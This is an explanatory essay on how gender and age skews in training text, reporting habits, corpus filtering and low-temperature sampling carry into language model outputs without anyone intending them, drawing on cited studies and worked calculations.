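# How skewed patterns in training text reach language model outputs without anyone intending it

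## What language models learn from text, and three ways an output can be biased

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers by repeating that prediction, one word after another. A model learns to predict from an enormous body of writing, its corpus, and picks up regularities that no single author meant to express. If surgeons in the corpus are mostly "he", the model will tend to write "he" for a surgeon, although nobody decided that it should. Researchers have measured many such patterns, often in gender and occupation. They agree much less about when a pattern amounts to bias, and about whether a text can be biased if nobody meant anything by it.

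### From corpus to output

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, the program draws a random number, picks a word in proportion to its probability, adds that word to the phrase and predicts again. This drawing of words is sampling. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For "he" and "she" the difference hardly matters.)

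The probabilities come from training, most of which is pretraining, the first and largest stage. The procedure takes a passage from the corpus, hides the next word and has the model predict it. It then compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the actual word would have been a little more probable. This is repeated for billions of words. Nobody has to mark the right answers by hand, because the text already contains them. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir point out in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that this lets developers use far more text than people could ever label, but gives them little control over the patterns in it.

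Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model might have to predict, including "The square root of 4 is [2]", one that ends with the name of the writer of *A Room of One's Own*, and "The professor said that [he]". Training treats the fact of arithmetic, the fact of literary history and the habit of writing about professors as men in the same way. If the training text contains enough sentences like the last one, training rewards the model for predicting "he".

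The size of the training data matters when asking whether anyone intended a bias. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data along with the models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than thirty thousand years to read that much, so nobody has read the whole corpus, and nobody could have checked and approved how it uses pronouns. A corpus also contains many points of view. *Do language models have an issue with gender?* (Hafner, 2025) lists feminist blogs, corporate diversity statements, gossip sites and men's-rights forums among the sources.

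Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a base model cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. When someone asked an early model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old."

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three steps:

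1. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict the responses in a large collection of example instructions and answers.
2. In preference alignment, people or another model compare two candidate answers, and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

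Each post-training step adjusts weights that pretraining has already set, so a pattern from the corpus may survive, shrink, grow or reverse. Which of these happens has to be measured. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) were able to measure it stage by stage for Olmo 3 in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, because the model's developers had released the base model and a version saved after each later step.

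When a user types a request, the model's weights normally stay fixed, and the model responds by sampling words. The lower the temperature setting, the more sampling favours likely words. So the share of "he" in a model's stories depends on both the temperature and the probabilities the model has learned.

People make choices throughout this process. They select and filter sources, write example answers, rank candidates and pick a temperature. But someone who decides to include a medical news site is hardly choosing the pronouns it uses for surgeons, which enter the training data with the rest of the text.

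### Skew and bias

A skew is an uneven association in a text or in a set of outputs, such as an occupation that appears mostly with "he". The term describes a statistical fact and implies no moral judgement. A bias is a skew, or a single output, that is objectionable by some stated standard.

Researchers often conflate the two, partly because "bias" has acquired several meanings over time. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) traces the English word to the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. Statisticians later used it for a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) contrasts that sense with social bias, which concerns skews that disadvantage particular groups. Engineers also call some of the adjustable numbers inside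 a neural network biases, with no negative meaning.

Surveys of the research confirm that researchers use the term "bias" inconsistently. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) sorted the abstracts of 6,520 papers by computer and found that some authors treat bias as a social problem and others as a parameter to tune. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their motives were often vague, with little argument about why the measured behaviour was wrong. In Ghosh and Wilson's review, 82% of 189 papers gave no working definition.

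*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) argues that every use of "bias" is relative to an unstated standard. The law may supply that standard for a hiring decision, but the paper argues that nothing supplies one for a story or a poem. It prefers to ask what position a model's text comes from rather than how far the text departs from neutrality. The diagnosis seems right, but the remedy is less compelling, since one can also keep the word "bias" and state the standard. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose definition Rudolph and colleagues adopt, allows for this by defining bias as a "systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness".

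How much hangs on the comparison is easiest to see with numbers. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models complete a short story about a talking animal of unstated gender, and collected 23,800 completions. The animal was "he" in 40.6% of them and "she" in 2.2%. In the rest it was mostly "it", or had no pronoun. Against an even split between "he" and "she", that is a very large skew. Against human writers the result looks different. When 1,327 people completed a nearly identical story, 39.9% wrote "he" and 13.4% wrote "she". The models used "he" about as often as people did, and what had almost vanished was "she". Among the animals with a gender, males outnumbered females by about eighteen to one in the models' stories and three to one in the people's. (The people were volunteers recruited by an online magazine, so they are a rough yardstick.)

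Amplification occurs when a model's output is more skewed than the baseline it is compared with. The term is meaningful only with a stated baseline, which may be the corpus, labour statistics or public belief. Suppose 75% of a country's surgeons are men, and a corpus refers to surgeons as "he" 90% of the time. A model that also writes "he" 90% of the time reproduces the skew in its corpus but amplifies the skew in the labour statistics.

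Accuracy cannot be the only standard for judging whether an output is biased. Rudolph and colleagues distinguish false generalisations from two kinds of true ones. Some true generalisations hold only because of present social arrangements. If teenage girls do worse than boys at mathematics in a sexist school system, for example, the difference might disappear with the sexism. Others would hold anyway but can still lead to unfair treatment. Women are on average shorter than men, but it is unfair to leave a particular woman off a basketball team for that reason, without looking at how she plays.

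### Three accounts of what makes an output biased

Three accounts differ on where the standard comes from. Each rests on its own notion of what an output means or does.

Speaker meaning is what someone intends to communicate by an utterance on a particular occasion. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the idea its modern form. If bias is a matter of speaker meaning, an output is biased when somebody meant something objectionable by it. This is an intent-based account, which is any account that locates bias in what some person or system meant or aimed at.

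Conventional meaning is the meaning that words and sentences have through a language community's shared practice, regardless of who produces them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example of "boot", which can name a car's luggage space in British English but names footwear in Canadian English. A lone speaker cannot change that just by wanting to. By this standard, an output is biased when the conventional meaning of its sentences is objectionable.

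Structural significance is the part a recurring pattern plays in maintaining unequal social standing between groups, regardless of anyone's intent or the words' literal meaning. On this account, a pattern of outputs is biased when it helps keep one group below another. Blodgett and colleagues pointed research in this direction when they asked their field to study how language and social hierarchies are connected.

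Speaker meaning and conventional meaning are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if they are produced with suitable intentions. They conclude that language models' outputs mean nothing, because the models lack such intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that when a chatbot produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They set aside whether the chatbot itself means anything by it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, an account of bias based on conventional meaning cannot apply to language models' outputs.

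### Four cases

The accounts can be tried on four cases.

1. A user wants readers to gather that a firm lowered its standards to hire a woman, and has a chatbot write copy that insinuates it. The copy might run: "She joined in the year the board relaxed its hiring criteria."
2. A model writes "women are worse drivers" in answer to a request that had nothing to do with women or driving.
3. A model writes one story about an operation. The request left the surgeon's gender open, and in the story the surgeon is "he".
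4. The same request, repeated, yields a million stories. The surgeon is "he" in nine out of ten.

The hiring copy serves someone's aim, though its words may be true and even bland. No user asked for the remark about drivers, but the sentence itself is disparaging. It is a generic, a generalisation that does not state how many women it covers. Hafner explains that a model trained on a mixed corpus can learn that "women are" is likely to continue with a sexist stereotype, and that this is part of how models learn to generate text, not a malfunction. Developers now train their models to suppress the crudest continuations, so a current assistant is less likely to produce the remark about drivers than an early base model was.

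The single surgeon story serves no aim and contains no claim. Models do produce text like this. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for how models handle gender in long texts, found that models add "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse when the input gave no gender.

The nine-in-ten figure is hypothetical, though older models came close to such ratios in some cases. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 models and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote "she" in over 45% of completions about stereotypically female occupations and "he" in fewer than 4%. Skews don't always follow stereotypes. Gadhia and colleagues found that Olmo 3 portrayed workers as women more often than US labour figures would predict, except in the most heavily male occupations.

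The million stories are the hard case because no single one looks wrong. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) distinguish instance harm, which a single output does by itself, from distributional harm, which appears only across many outputs. Their example of an instance harm is a slur. They write that the sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but that a model might do harm in the aggregate if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender with no cue from the context.

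A skewed pattern is hard to detect in a single output and easier to detect across many. Suppose a reader has one story with a male surgeon, and wonders whether it came from a model that writes "he" nine times in ten or from one that writes "he" half the time. The skewed model is only 1.8 times as likely to produce that story (0.9 against 0.5). But it is about forty times as likely to produce a set of ten stories in which nine use "he".

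It is also not possible to find the faulty stories and correct them. An even split would still leave 500,000 stories with a male surgeon, and each could be identical to a story in the skewed set. Reducing the share of male surgeons from nine in ten to five in ten means changing 400,000 of the million stories, and nothing about any particular story marks it as one that should change.

The same model, given the same request, can produce both the single surgeon story and the million. The only difference is how many outputs someone examines. No user asked for the ratio, and none of the stories states that surgeons are men. If each story goes to a different reader, no reader sees the pattern, and someone can find it only by collecting the stories and counting.

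## How text becomes skewed without any author meaning it

Like the million stories, a corpus can be skewed even when nothing is wrong with any single sentence in it. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences about surgeons, each true of one particular surgeon, such as "Dr Hale said he would operate on Tuesday" or "The surgeon finished her shift at nine." The surgeon is "he" in 700 of them and "she" in 300. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and no author has said anything about surgeons in general. Yet a model trained on this corpus will tend to favour "he", because "he" appears with "surgeon" more than twice as often as "she" does.

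One of these authors wanted to tell a family when the operation would be, and another was describing a long day. Each author's intention explains why their sentence reads as it does, but not the ratio, which none of them chose or could have known.

The share of sentences about surgeons that use "he" might match the share of surgeons who are men. If 70% of surgeons are men and writers mention all surgeons equally often, about 70% of the sentences will use "he". But the result would be similar if only 60% of surgeons were men and writers mentioned each man 1.5 times as often as each woman. About 69% of the sentences would then use "he" (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 for the men, against 0.4 for the women). In that case the corpus amplifies the skew in the workforce, even though every sentence in it is true.

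### Who writes, and who gets written about

The people who write online are not a representative sample of the population. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) cites studies from 2013 and 2011 which found that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors were disproportionately male, though the proportions may have changed since. Developers often use text from both sites for training. Web text is also unevenly distributed across countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of 365 million web documents that Google used to train its T5 model, and estimated that 51.3% of the corpus's pages came from servers in the United States. India, with many tens of millions of English speakers, had only 3.4% as many pages as the US.

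Text can skew toward "he" because of whom it describes. The evidence for this is better than for the effect of having mostly male writers, who also write about women. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 study that found fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies were about women. An encyclopedia that covers the generals, ministers and professors of past centuries will have mostly men in its biographies, even if its current editors are scrupulous.

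The rest of the web looks similar. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took samples from the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to build many corpora. Their software picked out people's names and matched them to a database derived largely from Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people, and roughly 21% of those mentions were of women. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the database lists more men than women and the software could only find people in it.

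Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in Dolma, the open corpus of about three trillion tokens used to train an earlier generation of Olmo models. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, with "homemaker" leaning furthest at 84.8%. In most occupations, the female share was also lower than women's share of the actual jobs in US labour statistics, so the corpus amplified the skew in the workforce. The method is crude, since "she thanked the surgeon" counts as a female mention whatever the surgeon's gender, but such errors are unlikely to make 192 occupations lean the same way.

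Gender skew can also be counted in languages that mark gender more heavily than English. An Italian speaker who is tired must say either "stanco" (masculine) or "stanca" (feminine). *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined such words in the training data of systems that translate speech into Spanish, French and Italian. On average, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of occurrences.

Not all text leans this way. Gadhia and colleagues found slightly more female than male words in the data used for Olmo 3's instruction tuning, a surplus of 7.7%. News text can also be more balanced than the workforce. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) placed 685 occupations on a scale from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male). The occupations averaged 0.08 in US census data, 0.15 in Google Images, and zero in a corpus of Google News articles collected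 by 2013.

Part of the difference between this result and the one for Dolma may come from the method. For the news text, the researchers used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that words appearing near similar words get similar numbers. An occupation counted as male if its numbers were closer to those of "he" and "man" than to those of "she" and "woman". The researchers then stretched the scale so that the most male and most female categories sat at its ends. This measures something different from a share of pronouns. Any figure for how male the text of the web is depends on the corpus and on what one counts.

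### What writers leave unsaid and what they mark

Someone who wrote about all surgeons equally often would still give a skewed picture of them, because people leave out what their readers already know. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. The gap made it hard to extract common knowledge from text, which was their aim. In about a trillion words of web text, phrases such as "my head" or "her head" occurred 18.9 million times and the equivalent phrases for the gallbladder 17,419 times, although nearly everyone has both. "Murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed". Writers said that someone "was late" 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.

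The distortion can make text mention a rare event more often than a common one. In the United States in 2006, there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event in which the plane was damaged. The web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the pattern to two habits. People give only as much information as the listener needs, a rule of conversation that Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. They also write about what interests them, which is why a report on a forest fire counts the houses but not the chipmunks. Reporting bias therefore comes from sensible intentions. Writers leave out breathing to avoid boring the reader, and none of them mean to say that murder is more common, but as a result text mentions murder more often than breathing.

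The same habits lead writers to mention what is unusual. People write "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil", and "a man with one leg" but hardly ever "a man with two legs". Brown hair is far more common than red hair, but in the web text "brown hair" appeared only about one and a half times as often as "red hair". Similarly, a writer who expects readers to imagine a surgeon as a man writes "female surgeon" for a woman but just "surgeon" for a man.

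Marking can make two counts of the same corpus give opposite results. In the invented corpus, suppose that 60 of the 300 sentences with "she" also contain "female surgeon", while only 5 of the 700 with "he" contain "male surgeon". Counting pronouns would put men ahead by seven to three, but counting the adjectives would put women ahead by twelve to one. Pronouns are the better guide here because English grammar makes them hard to avoid. Writers who would never mention that a surgeon is a man still write "he" in the next sentence, unless they rephrase or use "they".

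English writers long used "he" for a person of unknown gender, so a surplus of "he" in pronoun counts may partly reflect grammar, as Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) point out in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*. They instead compared the contexts in which words appear. Using embeddings from 630 billion words of web text, they measured how closely 30 words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", resembled words for men and words for women. The words for people were closer to the words for men, a medium-sized difference by the usual conventions (0.465 standard deviations).

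A second result from Bailey and colleagues fits the idea of marking more closely. They took 538 words for personality traits and had three raters pick out those that were stereotypical of one gender. Words for women appeared in contexts more like those of stereotypically female traits than those of stereotypically male ones. Words for men were about equally close to both, for example to "compassionate" and "brave". Writers of this text tend to mention men in connection with the full range of human traits, and women with a narrower set. This pattern can arise even if no single author believes that men are the normal kind of person.

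Models don't reproduce reporting bias exactly. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi found that earlier language models estimated the likelihood of common but seldom mentioned events more sensibly than raw text counts would, but overestimated very rare events by even more than their training text overrepresented them.

### What collectors filter out

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. They remove spam, duplicates and text they consider offensive or badly written. These decisions affect the whole corpus, and although they are seldom about gender, they can change how often women appear in it.

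The best-known case is C4. Its makers discarded every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. The list includes "sex", so the filter would remove a page about sex discrimination as well as pornography. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a document removed.

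Filtering with the list also changed the mix of dialects in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to guess each document's dialect. The filter removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Of the documents that remained, 97.8% were classed as White-aligned English.

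That audit is five years old, but Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the same word list and six other filters on their 2024 web samples. The list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. It also removed women more often than men among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, at slightly lower rates. Five of the seven filters targeted offensive words or toxic content, and these generally removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. The other two measured quality by comparing each document with text that developers regard as good, and they removed mentions of men at higher rates. One of them, trained to recognise the kind of page that Reddit users recommend, removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women.

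Applied to the samples, the word list would lower women's share of all mentions from about 21.5% to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based filter would raise it to about 24.7%. The Reddit-based filter, which has nothing to do with gender or offence, therefore changes the balance about ten times as much as the list does. The list has a more noticeable effect on which women remain. Among the Western women removed by the filters for offensive content, the most frequent occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most frequent before filtering. Some collectors would no doubt want those mentions removed.

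A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), ran four filters over web sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin. The filters disproportionately flagged mentions of women and transgender people. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 word list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs showed the reverse pattern, at 3.5% and 5.7%, because it contained no slurs aimed at transgender people. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and judged that 88.5% of what the filters had flagged should be kept. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure for flagged text in general may be lower.

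Quality filters also favour some writers over others. *AboutMe* (2024) grouped websites by what their owners wrote about themselves, to see whose pages the filters keep. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of image data, reviews earlier audits, including one of the filter used for GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT. That filter was more likely to rate a school's text as high quality if the school was large, urban and in a wealthy area. Its developers had trained it to recognise text resembling Wikipedia and similar sources and, as far as anyone knows, did not intend it to favour particular schools.

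### Text that does mean to disparage women

Some authors do intend what the surgeon sentences leave unsaid. Someone who posts "women make terrible surgeons" on a forum states the claim outright and wants readers to believe it. When a model trained on the post writes something similar, its output traces back, at least in part, to a person who meant it. Readers may naturally suspect that most of the bias in language models comes from text of this kind.

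Nobody seems to have measured how much each kind of text contributes. To do so, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the hostile text, and compare the outputs. There are only rough estimates of how much hostile text there is. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, each of the four filters aimed at hate or toxicity flagged fewer than 1% of the sentences that named a person. These counts are unreliable because filters can flag harmless text and miss hostile text. The most frequent matches for one list of supposedly hateful terms included "married to". Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues took 257,210 sentences that had passed all their filters and ran them through another model, built to screen chatbot conversations. It classed 2,948 of them, about 1%, as toxic or demeaning.

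If hostile text is that rare, it can hardly account for the skew in pronouns. Adding ten hostile sentences to the invented corpus, all of them calling surgeons "he", raises the share of "he" only from 70% to 70.3%. But unlike the other thousand sentences, these ten contain a claim about women in general. They may strongly affect how a model continues "women are" and have very little effect on whether it calls a surgeon "he". The two kinds of text probably produce different kinds of output, and a single percentage for the contribution of each would hide that.

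Text from reputable sources can also carry an unflattering association. Dodge and colleagues gave a model derived from T5 294,000 questions that each asked it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". In the C4 corpus, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles and zero in its *Al Jazeera* articles. The *Times* reporters were presumably not trying to disparage Arabs. Dodge and colleagues note that they showed a match between the text and the model, not a causal link.

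### When text departs from the world

Age is a cleaner test of distortion than the gender of surgeons, because text that mostly shows surgeons as men could simply reflect the profession. According to the US census, working women and men have not clearly differed in age since 2009, and workers in occupations with more women are neither younger nor older than those in other occupations. If online material shows women as younger, it misrepresents the workforce.

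For a 2025 study in *Nature*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan compared the ages of women and men on YouTube, Flickr, IMDb, Wikipedia and Google, using almost 1.4 million pictures and videos. The largest set came from Google searches for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour". Three people judged the gender and age of each face. Women appeared younger than men, even when the searches specified gender, as in "female doctor" and "male doctor". Because the judges might have shared the stereotype, the researchers also used photographs of celebrities with public birth dates. The women were younger by 6.5 years on IMDb, 5.35 years in Google Images and 3.27 years on Wikipedia. These gaps can't come from the judges, though they partly reflect whom the entertainment industry employs.

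To compare directly with the census, Guilbeault and colleagues matched 867 of the categories to occupations. The comparison is coarse because the census gave ages by gender for only five broad industries. In sales, services and production, the working women were older than the men in every year examined, while Google Images showed the men as older. The gap was slightly larger for occupations with higher status and pay, with correlations of about 0.1 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

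The researchers used nine language models to measure how text associates gender with age. They wrote 50 pairs of sentences that differed only in gender, such as "he is a boy" and "she is a girl", and similar pairs for youth and age. They used these pairs to place social categories on two scales inside each model, one from female to male and one from young to old. In GPT-2 Large, the model they relied on most, the categories' positions on the two scales had a correlation of 0.87. Categories used like male words also tended to be used like words for older people, with "intern" towards the young, female end and "chairman of the board" towards the old, male end. The other eight models gave similar results.

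The link between women and youth in the text is strong evidence that text can misrepresent the world, since the census shows no relation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from images, because it concerns how words are used and not how old particular women are said to be. The same text also carried accurate information about age, since its associations predicted some real age differences between occupations.

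An experiment tested whether such material affects people. The 459 participants, from a nationally representative US sample, looked up pictures on Google. One group searched for occupations and the other for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Both groups estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had chosen a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had chosen a picture of a man for the same occupation. But participants chose their own pictures, so those who already thought of an occupation as young and female may have chosen pictures that matched.

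A comparison with the other group partly solves that problem. People who had seen no pictures of workers already gave estimates 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought of as mostly female. Among those who had searched for the occupations, the gap in estimates between female and male pictures was wider by a further 0.84 years. That is much smaller than 5.46 years, and a more believable estimate of the pictures' effect. People who form such beliefs may later write about the occupations, but the experiment did not track whether they did.

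Finally, the researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini in June 2024, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most of the requests included a name, and the female and male names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. The requests didn't mention age, but on average ChatGPT made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger than those with male names, had them graduate 1.3 years more recently, and gave them 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience.

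The researchers then had ChatGPT score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each additional year of age added 0.04 points more for men than for women. Older men therefore scored highest, by a small margin, but young women scored higher than young men.

Most of these models are old. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019, and several others, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, are older. Their age matters little for measuring text, because an old model still reflects the text it was trained on, and the nine models cover text collected between 2013 and 2023. Age matters more for the résumé test, which measured how one product behaved in 2024. That product is several generations behind the assistants people use now, so the test's results can't be applied to them without a new test.

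The study also does not identify which of the many causes first linked women with youth. Writers may mention older women less often, or note a woman's age when it strikes them as unusual, and film studios may hire younger actresses. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says the causal explanation is "likely complex". AI companies keep their training methods secret, which makes it even harder to trace a biased résumé to the text that influenced it.

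## How training and sampling carry the skew into outputs

The invented corpus of 1,000 sentences about surgeons, 700 with "he" and 300 with "she", is small enough to show exactly what training does with a skew. Suppose a model has read one of these sentences up to the pronoun, and nothing so far reveals the surgeon's gender. It gives "he" a probability of q and, to keep the calculation simple, we assume it gives "she" the remaining 1 − q.

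### Why training penalises an even split

Training scores each prediction with a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave that word a probability of 1, the loss is zero. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.1 it is 2.303. (The unit is the nat.) The next word is "he" in 70% of the sentences and "she" in 30%, so the average loss is

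−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest where its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), equals zero. This happens at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611 nats. A model that gave the two pronouns equal chances would have a loss of 0.693, and one that went up to q = 0.9 would have a loss of 0.765. Training therefore favours a model that matches the proportions in the corpus over one that evens them out or exaggerates them.

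Training reaches this point in small steps. Each sentence with "he" pushes the model towards "he" by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each sentence with "she" pushes it back by an amount proportional to q. If the model starts at an even split, the 700 "he" sentences give a total push of 350 and the 300 "she" sentences give a total push of 150, so q rises. The pushes balance when 700(1 − q) = 300q, which again gives q = 0.7.

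The formula contains only the proportions of the two pronouns, so its minimum is in the same place whether men make up 70% of surgeons, writers mention male surgeons more often, or a filter removed some mentions of female surgeons. What the 1,000 authors wanted to tell their readers doesn't affect it either.

The result holds separately for each kind of context. Nearly all sentences in a corpus that begin like "Maria, the surgeon, said that" continue with "she", so the loss is lowest when the model predicts "she" with near certainty. Real models don't reach the minimum loss because they have a limited number of weights, which all contexts share, so what a model learns about one occupation affects its predictions about others.

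### How sampling enlarges a majority

A model that has learned q = 0.7 and samples in proportion to its probabilities will write "he" for 70% of surgeons, which reproduces the skew in the corpus without amplifying it. But developers and users often sample at a lower temperature, usually to get steadier or more accurate answers.

In the standard definition, which Gadhia and colleagues also use, the program divides the model's raw score for each word by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. With two words, one of which has probability p, the new probability of that word is

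p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

The odds of "he" are 7 to 3, or about 2.33, and the formula raises them to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 5.44, or a probability of about 0.85. A temperature of 0.2 raises them to the fifth power, about 69, or a probability of 0.99. The table applies the formula to four starting points.

| Temperature | Learned share of "he": 30% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
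|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 23.0% | 57.1% | 77.0% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 59.9% | 84.5% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 73.2% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| Always the likeliest word | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row describes a program that always picks the likeliest word. It would call every surgeon "he", and its output would not reflect the 300 sentences with "she". The weights are the same in every row, so this amplification comes entirely from how the program picks words. Someone who lowers the temperature to get fewer mistakes in a summary also unintentionally gets fewer female surgeons.

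Temperatures below 1 widen the gender differences between occupations. An occupation that the model links with women, like the one in the 30% column, becomes more female in the outputs, while the others become more male. Temperatures above 1 pull every occupation towards an even split (at T = 2, the 70% becomes about 60%), but they never turn a minority into a majority.

An experiment by Thaler and colleagues seems at first to contradict the formula. They had three versions of Olmo 7B, a model trained on the Dolma corpus, write more than three million texts about 220 occupations. They used four sampling settings: ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.7, sampling from only the 40 most likely words, and sampling from only the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. The sampling settings and prompt wording together explained less than 3% of the variation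 in how often the texts were about women.

The result is consistent with the formula because the settings were mild. At a temperature of 0.7, the formula moves 70% only to 77%, and neither of the other two methods would exclude "she" in the surgeon example. Most of the variation is also between occupations, since the gap between homemakers and welders is far larger than any change these settings could make. If the share of women varied between occupations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one of the four settings moved every share by seven points, the settings would explain only about 2% of the variation. A test at a temperature of 0.2 would be more informative.

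The formula also describes a single choice between two words, but a story can establish a character's gender at any of several points. The first sign may be a name, a title or the word "mother", and at each point the alternatives to "he" include words that don't indicate gender. After a female name appears, "she" becomes very likely at any temperature. The share of stories about men will therefore usually move in the direction the formula gives, but by a different amount.

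### Associations between words that never occur together

A model can lean towards "he" for an occupation even if its corpus never mentions that occupation near a pronoun, because words can be linked through other words that appear near both. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) illustrates this with *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae. They seldom appear in the same text, but both often appear near "outnumbered" because each involves a small force fighting a much larger one. This shared neighbour is evidence that the two are related, and the chain between two words can be much longer.

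Models pick up such links because they cannot store a separate fact about every pair of words. Instead, they represent words that appear in similar contexts with similar lists of numbers, as word embeddings do. Suppose a corpus mentions phlebologists, who treat veins, only in sentences without pronouns, such as "The phlebologist closed the incision." The surrounding words resemble those around "surgeon", so a model will predict pronouns for phlebologists much as it does for surgeons. Someone who read every mention of phlebologists in the corpus would find no skew and no opinion about their gender.

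Text of this indirect kind does seem to contribute to what models learn. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took early versions of the Olmo 2 models and found facts that each had just learned, such as the capital of France. They returned to the previous saved version, replaced every document in the next stretch of training text that mentioned both France and Paris (and likewise for the other facts), and trained again. The model did worse on these facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a method that always guesses the most common answer. When they instead replaced every document that mentioned either name, the learning disappeared. Documents that mention only one of the two names therefore seem to help. The evidence is not conclusive, because the second change replaced far more text, up to 44% of the documents, and because the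 model may have drawn on text from earlier in training.

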